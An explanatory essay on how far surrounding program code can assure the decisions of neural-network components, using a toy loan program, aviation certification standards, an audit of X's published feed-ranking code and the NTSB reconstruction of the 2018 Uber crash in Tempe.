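# What surrounding program code can and cannot assure about the decisions of a learned model

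## What it means to assure a program that contains a learned part

Many computer programs now use a neural network for one step of their work. A lender's program passes an application to a network and gets back a score. An aircraft's steering program gets its distance from the runway centreline from a network that processes camera images. Such a network is a *learned component* because its behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers that a training procedure fitted to data, rather than from instructions that someone wrote. The rest of the program is *wrapper code*, the readable code that prepares the inputs, applies rules and thresholds, keeps a log and can block the result.

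*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A *guarantee* is assurance backed by a proof that the specification holds whenever the assumptions hold. Engineers have long had methods for assuring ordinary code, and aviation has some of the strictest. Those methods still work on the wrapper, but most of them fail on the model's weights, for different reasons.

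The following program, for a small lender, has both parts.

```
def decide(applicant):
    score = None
    decision = "refuse"
    if applicant.age >= 18:
        score = model(applicant.income, applicant.debt, applicant.years_in_job)
        if score >= 0.7:
            decision = "approve"
    log.write(applicant.id, score, decision)
    return decision
```

The program refuses anyone under 18 without calling the model. For everyone else it calls the model for a score between 0 and 1 and approves at 0.7 or above. It writes a log line in either case.

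### From inputs to a score

Suppose the model is a very small network. Its inputs are income (x₁), debt (x₂) and years in the current job (x₃), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, stand between the inputs and the output. Each multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A last step combines the two units and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

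```
h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.3)
h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5x₃)
z  = 1.5h₁ − h₂ − 0.1
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

For an applicant with income 0.8, debt 0.5 and job tenure 0.4, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.4 and z is 1.0. The score is 0.73, so the wrapper approves the application. Larger networks stack many such layers and can have billions of weights.

Training produced the weights 2 and −1; nobody chose them. It starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, and computes a number L that measures how far the scores were from the outcomes. It then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers L (w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step), and repeats this many thousands of times. Every past loan therefore influences every weight. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*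 (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) restricts its analysis to networks whose weights stay frozen once training ends, as the lender's model's weights do.

The effect of a single weight depends on the other weights and on the applicant. Changing the −1 on income in h₂ to −2 raises the score of the applicant above from 0.73 to 0.80. For someone with the same income and tenure but a debt of 0.1, the change has no effect, because h₂ is zero before and after. Doubling every number inside h₁ and halving the 1.5 that multiplies it also leaves the score of every possible applicant unchanged. So the size of a single weight cannot, on its own, implement a requirement.

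### Ordinary software assurance, and where it stops

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels from A to E according to how bad a failure would be, with A for "catastrophic" and E for no effect on safety. The more severe the potential failure, the more objectives the developer must meet. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) summarises the standard's purpose as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else". The "nothing else" part is harder to show, because a program can pass a test for every requirement and still contain behaviour that nobody asked for.

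Developers start from written requirements. The lender might require that the program never approve a minor, log every decision, approve only at a score of 0.7 or more, and give a high score to people who will repay. Developers then trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. The age condition traces to the rule on minors, and a line that traced to no requirement would stand out. The repayment requirement traces to the call to the model but can't be traced any further. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the tracing objectives of DO-178C are not achievable for a trained model, because no one can map its automatically tuned values to specific functions. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) make a related point in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, that the parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them.

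*Code review* meets the same obstacle. A second engineer can read the nine lines above and notice, say, a 17 where the rule requires 18. A patient reader can also work out some of the toy network's behavior. More debt lowers h₁ and raises h₂, so it never raises the score. But job tenure has a positive weight in both units, which push the score in opposite directions. For an applicant with income 0.1 and debt 0.6, h₁ is zero whatever the tenure, and longer tenure lowers the score, from 0.23 at the bottom of the scale to 0.15 at the top. No requirement called for that. It doesn't change the decision, because both scores are far below the 0.7 threshold, but a lender who later set interest rates by the score would charge some people more for having kept their jobs. This happened in a network with only six input weights, and in one of ordinary size a reviewer has no realistic chance of finding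 such an effect by reading.

DO-178C has a category that may seem to fit numbers of this kind, *parameter data items*, which are files such as configuration tables that change what a program does without changing its executable code. The lender's 18 and 0.7 could be stored in such a file. The standard requires the developer to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is easy for two thresholds, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

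*Structural coverage* is a check on the tests themselves. Engineers run the tests they derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code ran. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes the aim as showing that the tests are adequate or producing the data to improve them. Code that no test reached may indicate a missing test or a function that should not exist. One measure, statement coverage, requires every line to run at least once, which one approved adult achieves in the loan program. Decision coverage requires every condition to come out both true and false, which takes three applicants: a minor, an adult who scores above the threshold and an adult who scores below it. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, applies where one decision combines several conditions, and requires tests to show that each condition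 can change the outcome by itself.

All these measures count paths through code, and a network has hardly any. Its code performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every input, while the weights determine its behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100 per cent code coverage. A developer could therefore meet the coverage objective without learning whether the tests were any good.

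Some networks are not deterministic, which is a further obstacle to assurance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, notes that identical inputs need not give identical outputs, so repeating a test proves little. This is true of language models that choose their words by sampling, but the lender's model does the same sum on the same numbers and returns the same score. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, industry engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes the outputs of learned models as "neither random nor unpredictable". The main difficulty is that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", a phrase *Fifty Years* quotes from an earlier aviation study, CoDANN II. Repeating a test of the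 loan model gives the same score each time, but it doesn't show how the model will score the next applicant.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet DO-178C, but only at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure still has some effect on safety. They treat the trained network as a detailed design document that programmers turn into code. The standard's objectives for such documents do not apply at Level D, so the weights need not be traceable, and the software can comply through tests against its high-level requirements. At least one product has met the standard at this level. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of a heavier algorithm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed a means of compliance for it. This approach is legitimate, and the pilot can ignore the advice,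 but it works because DO-178C requires little at Level D, and it does not make the weights any less opaque.

### What a proof about the loan program covers

The last conventional method is formal proof, which is easy to apply to the wrapper. Whatever number the model returns, the decision can be "approve" only if the line that sets it has run. That line runs only inside the age condition, so the applicant's recorded age must be at least 18. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds for a good model, a bad one, or next year's replacement.

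A reader can also prove that every decision leaves a log line, because the program writes to the log before it returns anything. An application may leave no line, because if the model crashes on a missing income figure, the program neither returns a decision nor writes to the log. Both proofs also depend on things outside the nine lines: the age on record is true, the log keeps what it receives, the language runs as documented, and the model's software only returns a number and does not alter the rest of the program's memory. The parts that must be correct for a guarantee to hold are its *trusted base*.

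The code provides no evidence about whether the score is *right*, and only partial evidence about whether it depends on a forbidden trait. The code shows that the model receives three numbers and that the applicant's sex is not among them, so sex cannot alter the score when those three numbers are fixed. But if women in the lender's region have shorter job tenures on average because of career breaks, the score may still differ systematically between women and men. Checking this requires data about applicants, which the code does not contain.

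A network is a mathematical function, so in principle one could prove things about its weights directly, but there are two obstacles. The first is the number of cases. Each hidden unit is either at zero or active, so a network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that guarantees for deep networks often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. The second obstacle is that a proof needs a specification, such as "more debt never raises the score". "Creditworthy people score highly" cannot serve as a specification until someone defines creditworthiness without referring back to the same past loans, and more computing power does not help with that.

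### Four questions about one refusal

If a 34-year-old applicant scores 0.69 and is refused, people who ask whether the system "worked" may mean any of four questions.

We can tell from the code and the log whether the program ran as written. Her age passed the check, 0.69 is below 0.7, and the log line reads "refuse".

Someone who has never seen the code can check whether an output meets a rule, because the check requires only the output and the rule. A program can run exactly as written and still fail this check. For example, if the law caps loans at some share of income and no programmer wrote the cap into the wrapper, the program can approve loans that are illegally large.

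Whether the decision is correct depends on whether she would have repaid the loan. Because the lender refused her, nobody will ever find out, and the records the lender could use to check its model contain only people the model approved.

Anyone with the weights can write out every multiplication that produced the network's score of 0.69. But she wants a reason for the score, and a list of multiplications doesn't give one. Feature attribution, which divides the score among the features of the application, is one attempt to supply a reason.

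Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. A network can make a correct decision for a bad reason, such as a quirk in one branch's records, and a faultless log can contain a long series of wrong decisions.

### Proof, statistics and procedure

The claim about minors is proved for every possible applicant, but a claim about the model's accuracy has to rest on statistics. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence. To support a rate below one in a billion, the lender would need three billion such tests. These figures apply only while new applicants resemble the test cases, and a recession can end that resemblance within a month.

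Procedural assurance is confidence that people followed a sound process, in which they documented the data, kept the test cases apart from the training cases, and recorded which version of the model went into service. Much of aviation's assurance is procedural. DO-178C defines assurance as "planned and systematic actions" that provide adequate confidence and evidence. For learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended the idea to what it calls learning assurance, which covers the data and the training as well as the result. EASA's (2026) reason is that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that a planned joint standard, ED-324, emphasises the development process, and it wants measurements of the deployed model's expected error, the confidence in that figure, and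 the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input.

The FAA has a point, because a reviewer can check the result of a development process by reading ordinary code but cannot check a model's weights that way. A perfectly documented training run could still have produced the oddity about job tenure, and statistics on the finished model would at least have a chance of catching it. Neither agency claims that this is enough for the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of ED-324 is to cover only levels C and D, and that EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B. EASA's own proposed rules were still unfinished in September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that they were awaiting the agency's responses to public comments.

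### The reference monitor

If a network's weights are hard to assure, one can try to rely entirely on a check between the network and the world. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described what such a check must be like. The report, written for the US Air Force, considered how people with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be hostile and able to run any program they liked. It proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that validates every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The idea carries over to networks because the monitor works without a theory of what the hostile program is trying to do.

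Anderson set three requirements, and the modern list has four because preventing bypass is listed separately. The lender's age condition can serve as the test case.

- It *cannot be bypassed*. If branch staff have a second screen that writes approvals straight into the payments database, the proof about minors remains valid and protects nobody.
- It *can be analysed*. The mechanism must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. One comparison of two numbers qualifies.
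- It is *always invoked*. A nightly batch job that skips the condition to save time breaks this, even if it does so for only one group of applicants.
- It is *tamper-proof*. Neither the applicant nor the model's software may be able to change the condition or the age on record.

Systems fail these demands in practice, sometimes several at once. Anderson's example was the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. Testing could not replace that analysis. Anderson wrote that when a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the only conclusion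 is that the system's security is unknown.

A *policy gate* applies the same idea to a learned component. It is code that checks each action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it according to fixed rules. A related design switches control to a simpler, trusted fallback. Either can be as strong as the proof about minors, and has the same limits. Anderson's panel left identifying users outside the concept and assumed that other measures would handle it. The lender's program makes the same assumption about checking the date of birth. If a sixteen-year-old enters a false one and nobody checks it, the age condition still works correctly, but the model scores her application like any other.

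## X's recommender: what reading the published code reveals

The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, has the same basic design as the lender's program. Ordinary code gathers posts, removes some and arranges the rest, and between these steps a neural network estimates how the user will react to each post. X has published much of this code, so outsiders can try to trace the system's decisions, though X keeps changing it.

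### Two repositories

Twitter released its first code on 31 March 2023, in a repository called twitter/the-algorithm. Elon Musk, the company's owner, wrote that anyone interested would be able to determine, "with reasonable accuracy", what the platform would probably show users. The company has made two substantive updates to this repository, in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines at once, some of which connect the feed to Grok, a large language model from Musk's company xAI.

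In January 2026 X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, describes the 2023 code as a sprawl of services with hundreds of hand-designed features, and the new code as a single transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a little connecting code around it. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the overview that accompanies the code, the transformer learns what is relevant from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. An update on 15 May 2026 added a small pre-trained model that anyone can run, but the overview still gave the scoring formula without its numbers.

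*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that X added the working weights and the code that filters posts on 13 August. The new release was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Any reading of the code will date quickly, since Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* had reported two further changes by 20 October.

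### From a request to a feed

The 2025 version of the code in the Twitter repository builds a feed in four stages, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026). The program first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. About half come from accounts the user follows and are found through a search index, according to X's overview of the repository, while other services look for promising posts from other accounts. A ranking model named Navi then predicts how the user will engage with each candidate, and the code turns the predictions into a score. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user, or flagged for safety. Finally, the program merges the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules, such as suggested accounts to follow.

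The xAI repository has the same outline with different parts. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. A model called Phoenix searches for similar posts elsewhere and then scores all the candidates. It can't compare candidates while scoring them, so a post's predictions do not depend on the other posts in the batch. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that the program selects 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because a visibility check runs after the ranking and may drop some posts.

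### The sum and the probabilities

Both repositories combine the model's predictions by adding them up:

```
score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ
```

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, and each w is the weight X gives that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, and reports that the August 2026 release cut the reply weight to 5.0. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the like weight in that release is still 0.5.

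Suppose that one user's feed has two candidates, and that likes and replies are the only actions that matter.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.185 | 0.100 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.2125 | 0.085 |

B ranks first under the 2023 weights, and A ranks first under the 2026 weights. The predictions are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the weights, which people at X chose. These weights are as open to inspection as the lender's threshold of 0.7.

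The steps that follow the sum in the August code are equally readable. The program multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user does not follow. If A comes from such an account and B is an original post from a followed account, A's score drops to 0.075 and B ranks first again. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and a third keeps 43.75 per cent.

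The weights multiply predictions about one user, and the formula never counts the likes or reports that a post has already received. A claim that one report cancels 468 likes spread through a misreading of the weights, which are −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like (234 divided by 0.5 is 468). A predicted 0.1 per cent chance that this user will report a post takes 0.234 off its score in this user's feed, which is more than A or B earned under either set of weights.

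Li and Gao argue that adding the predicted actions into one score matters more than the weights. In a sum, any action can stand in for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that many people will like and nobody will answer can still rank high. They rebuilt the 2023 ranking in a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and classed posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46.4 per cent of the engagement with high-credibility ones. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce it. Li and Gao treat replies and quotes as signs of thought, which is debatable, since a reply can be an insult.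 A simulation also can't establish what happened on X itself, but nobody could have built this one without the published formula.

The formula does not explain why B's chance of a reply is 0.015, because that number comes from a trained network, as the lender's score did. The model that xAI published in May is a miniature with two layers. X gave outside researchers early access to the August release, and they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the code works, but a network trained separately has its own weights, and its predictions can differ from those of the network that X uses. Even with X's weights, researchers would need methods for tracing the network's internal steps to explain its predictions.

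### Reading 615,000 lines backwards

Few people have audited a recommender by reading its code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and it covered news apps. Their own audit covers the Twitter repository after the 2025 update. They excluded the xAI repository because it appeared after they had started and X's help pages still refer to the older one.

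The audited code runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to realistically read from start to finish, and it omits the weights, thresholds and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore work backwards from the feed that the user sees. They first list the components that X has publicly described as live or recently changed. They then start where the code assembles the timeline and check whether the feed pipeline can reach each component, because a repository can contain code that nothing calls. They trace every signal that a reachable component uses back to its origin, and record a dead end if the trail leaves the repository.

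They sort the components into four classes:

- *Class I, fully inspectable*: the repository contains both the logic and the values. One example is the formula that converts an account's raw reputation r into a score, 130 + 5.21 ln(r), rounded and kept between 0 and 100.
- *Class II, parameter-dependent*: the logic is visible, but X sets the values outside the code. The factor that lowers the score of posts from strangers has a default of 0.75, which X can override.
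- *Class III, interface only*: the code calls an outside service or model and shows what comes back. The component that attaches Grok's annotations to posts belongs here.
- *Class IV, opaque*: the repository contains only a name, such as that of an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra routes into the feed.

Under this scheme, the lender's age rule is Class I. The 0.7 would become Class II if the lender moved it to a private file. The model is Class III for anyone without its weights.

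A single post can pass through all four classes. Bekavac and Mayer follow a reply by an author with X's blue checkmark, shown to someone who does not follow the author. About 35 sources can supply such posts, and settings outside the code determine which sources run (Class II). A hard-coded filter drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old (Class I). Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement (Class III), and the code adds up the predictions using weights that X did not publish (Class II). Because the post is a reply and comes from an account the viewer does not follow, two default factors of 0.75 reduce its score to 0.5625 of the original. If X has switched them on, four filters then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The code places the remaining posts among about twenty other modules, including a video carousel that relies on a product missing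 from the repository (Class IV).

The age filter is the closest thing here to the lender's rule on minors. Whatever Navi predicts, no post older than 48 hours gets a score in the main pipeline. But the carousel appears in the same feed, and nobody outside X can tell whether the age limit applies to its videos. In Anderson's terms, a reader can analyse this check but can't establish that nothing bypasses it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that age limits in the xAI repository differ from source to source, so the 48-hour result doesn't carry over to that code.

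### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code on the path to the feed depends on something that X left out.

| The code depends on | Missing from the repository | What a reader cannot learn | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | Model, inputs, learned weights | How it scores posts | III |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | Model, definitions of its engagement types | Whether and how it ranks | III |
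| Interest-similarity scores | Services that supply them, a switch | How shared interests affect ranking | III |
| Account reputation | Job settings, data | How reputation affects ranking | II |
| Grok's annotations | Prompts, model, code that stores the results | How Grok arrives at a label | III |
| Grok's label definitions | Full label set, including political labels | What the labels mean | IV |
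| Grok's topic numbers | The numbers, which X redacted | Which topic a score refers to | III |
| Table of evergreen posts | The process that fills it | What makes a post evergreen | IV |
| Index of evergreen videos | The process that fills it | Which videos can appear at any age | III |
| Gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | The process that assigns them | Who receives them | IV |
| Video carousel | The entire product | Which rules apply to its videos | IV |
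| 30 ranking weights | Values in use | Which behaviour X rewards | II |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen channels and logging | Values in use | Which components run at all | II |

The 30 ranking weights all have a default of 0.0. With these defaults, the published program would give every post a base score of zero. A reader can learn from the code that the system predicts replies, likes and screenshots, but not which of these raise a post's score.

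Reading X's code no longer reveals how much the blue checkmark, which users can buy through a subscription, affects a post's score. In March 2023, if an author had the checkmark, the code multiplied the scores of their posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code has no such multiplier, and the checkmark is now one of the inputs to Navi. It may still raise or lower a post's score, but X has moved any such effect from the wrapper into the learned component.

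Grok's labels have a similar problem, because the repository never defines "spam", "low quality" or "slop". The model decides which posts fit these terms, and the code receives its output. Grok labels each post once and the system stores the labels, so later decisions about the post use the same ones. But an auditor who ran Grok on the post again might get a different label, so Bekavac and Mayer say that auditors would need the stored outputs as well as the prompts and the model.

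One of the labels classifies a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, it does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, scoring factor or model input that uses it. The program can, however, count how many posts of each kind it served to a user and log the counts with the user's ID, though this logging is off by default. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes a precedent from 2023, when the code sent metrics for posts by Democrats, Republicans and Musk to the platform that Twitter had used to decide whether to launch new features. If engineers drop a feature because it lowers one of these metrics, the label has shaped the feed in a way that a code audit would miss, because no ranking code uses the label.

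The reachability check prevented a different kind of error, which is reporting mechanisms that X no longer runs. The 2025 update rebuilt the feed around one main pipeline and left three pipelines from 2023 in place. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the current code defines nowhere, including 17 engagement weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. The July 2023 version defines all 36, and nothing in the 2025 feed calls the code that uses them. Without the check, these parameters would look like further dead ends, and suspicious ones, and Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made the error themselves.

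The check covers only the pipelines in the published code, and X may run others. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the published code has been updated only twice in three years, so it can't reflect changes made at that pace. Outsiders also can't confirm that X ran the published version, and accident investigators have to establish the same thing about the code they examine.

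### Watching what the feed does

Most audits of recommenders examine the results, not the code. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 5,000 X users for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's summary, switching on the For You feed shifted users' opinions towards more conservative views, and the effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. The researchers also analysed the posts and found that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist content and ranked traditional news outlets lower. An earlier study by Twitter, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries.

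These studies can measure what the feed does to people, which the code can't show. Because they compare the whole feed with an alternative, they don't require Navi's weights or Grok's prompts, but they also can't isolate which part of the system causes the slant. It could arise in the sources that supply candidates, in the ranking model, or in the advantage that paying accounts may have.

The absence of any political rule in the ranking code is compatible with the *Nature* study's finding. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026) quotes a critic of the January 2026 release who argues that populist and right-wing accounts use insults, emotional content and disinformation to draw a disproportionate share of reactions. If so, a model trained to predict reactions will favour those accounts without any programmer writing a rule about politics. The argument has the same form as the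 one about women and job tenure in the lender's data. It is a plausible explanation for X but unproven, since testing it would require access to the ranking model or its training data.

### What X withholds, and what European law can demand

The August version leaves out the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says spammers and other bad actors could use them to evade enforcement. Yet Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that anyone can now run the systems that filter out rule-breaking posts. These statements can both be true if he meant the code that acts on a label and not the model that assigns it. X also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where a random selection of eligible users can see which labels their accounts and posts have received. Published code can't show them this, but the page doesn't tell them why a model chose a label.

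Even a partial release is useful. After the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that predicted negative feedback carried a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they disliked. It also warned that people could use the same information to game the ranking.

Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and security justify some omissions. They object that outsiders cannot judge which ones are justified, since X alone decides what to publish. The security argument is strong for spam detection, where a spammer who knows the threshold can stay just below it. It is much weaker for the ranking weights, which X withheld from the 2025 Twitter repository, because X published the successor system's weights less than a year later. It also seems weak for withholding who assigns the gold checkmark,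 since knowing this would probably not help spammers.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes part of this decision away from the platform. It places special duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, for example to elections, public health and minors. The articles name the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language (Article 27) and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling (Article 38). Article 40(3) lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic, and Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data that they need to study systemic risks. Article 40(4) neither mentions source code nor excludes it. X published its code voluntarily.

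In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for three breaches, which concerned its advertising repository, researchers' access to data and the misleading design of its checkmark. None of them concerned ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended its formal proceedings against X to the risks of the recommender, including those of the switch to a version based on Grok.

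Vetted researchers can use the list of dead ends to make specific requests. To find out what the paid checkmark does, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking for the scores of matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. This is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one input to see whether the output changes. X could run the test without publishing Navi. The result would show how much the checkmark changes a post's score, but not how the network computes that score.

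## The Tempe crash: what logs can reconstruct

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system that Uber had fitted to the car, a Volvo XC90, was in control at the time. Outsiders cannot confirm which code X runs, but Uber told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) which software version the car was running and gave the board the recorded data. The NTSB used this data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its final report, HAR-19/03.

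### The last six seconds

The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It changed its own plan only if an object's predicted path crossed the car's.

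The NTSB's timeline of the crash runs as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What the system or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | Had no tracking history after the change |
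| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Used history, as the class was unchanged |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and the left lane | Lost the history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | Had no history after the change |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Used history again |
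| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Could no longer steer around her; began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Ended the suppression, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator took the wheel |
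| 0 | | | | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | | Operator braked |

The car lost a little speed before the alarm because the system was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, not because it was responding to the pedestrian. The system had detected her about 350 feet ahead, which was early enough, since the car could have braked from 44 mph to a standstill in 2.1 seconds. But it made wrong predictions until too little time was left to brake.

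### How the surrounding rules made the outcome worse

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, describes the classifier's sensors and possible outputs but doesn't explain how it reached an output. The rules that acted on those outputs are much clearer, because they are wrapper code and the log shows what they did.

Under one rule, the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. The woman was moving steadily across the road, but after each change the system had only a single position for her and no velocity, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, which was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that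 it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Another rule delayed braking in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. The system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but got no warning when it began. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. If a collision was still avoidable after that second, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

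At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, braking at once within these limits would have slowed the car by about 8 mph before impact, instead of 4 mph. The delay therefore made the impact harder, but the car lost far more time because of the rule about tracking history.

Uber had also removed a fallback by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10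 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, restaged the crash and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Investigators could measure her inattention because Uber had a camera that recorded where its operators looked, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage and had not used it to prevent her inattention. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in the car five months before the crash.

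### Why "vehicle" became "other"

The log records when each classification changed but not why. Records of the classifier's scores for each class would help, because two nearly equal scores suggest a different problem from a high score for the wrong class. They still wouldn't show what in the sensor data had changed the scores.

The NTSB's explanation of the misclassification is inconsistent. One passage says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. That explains why the system predicted the wrong path, since it had no crossing goal to assign, but not why it assigned the wrong class. Elsewhere the report says the system could identify pedestrians but was not designed to account for jaywalking, and it treats the failed classification as a separate limitation. The second account fits the evidence better,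 but it leaves the classifier's failure unexplained.

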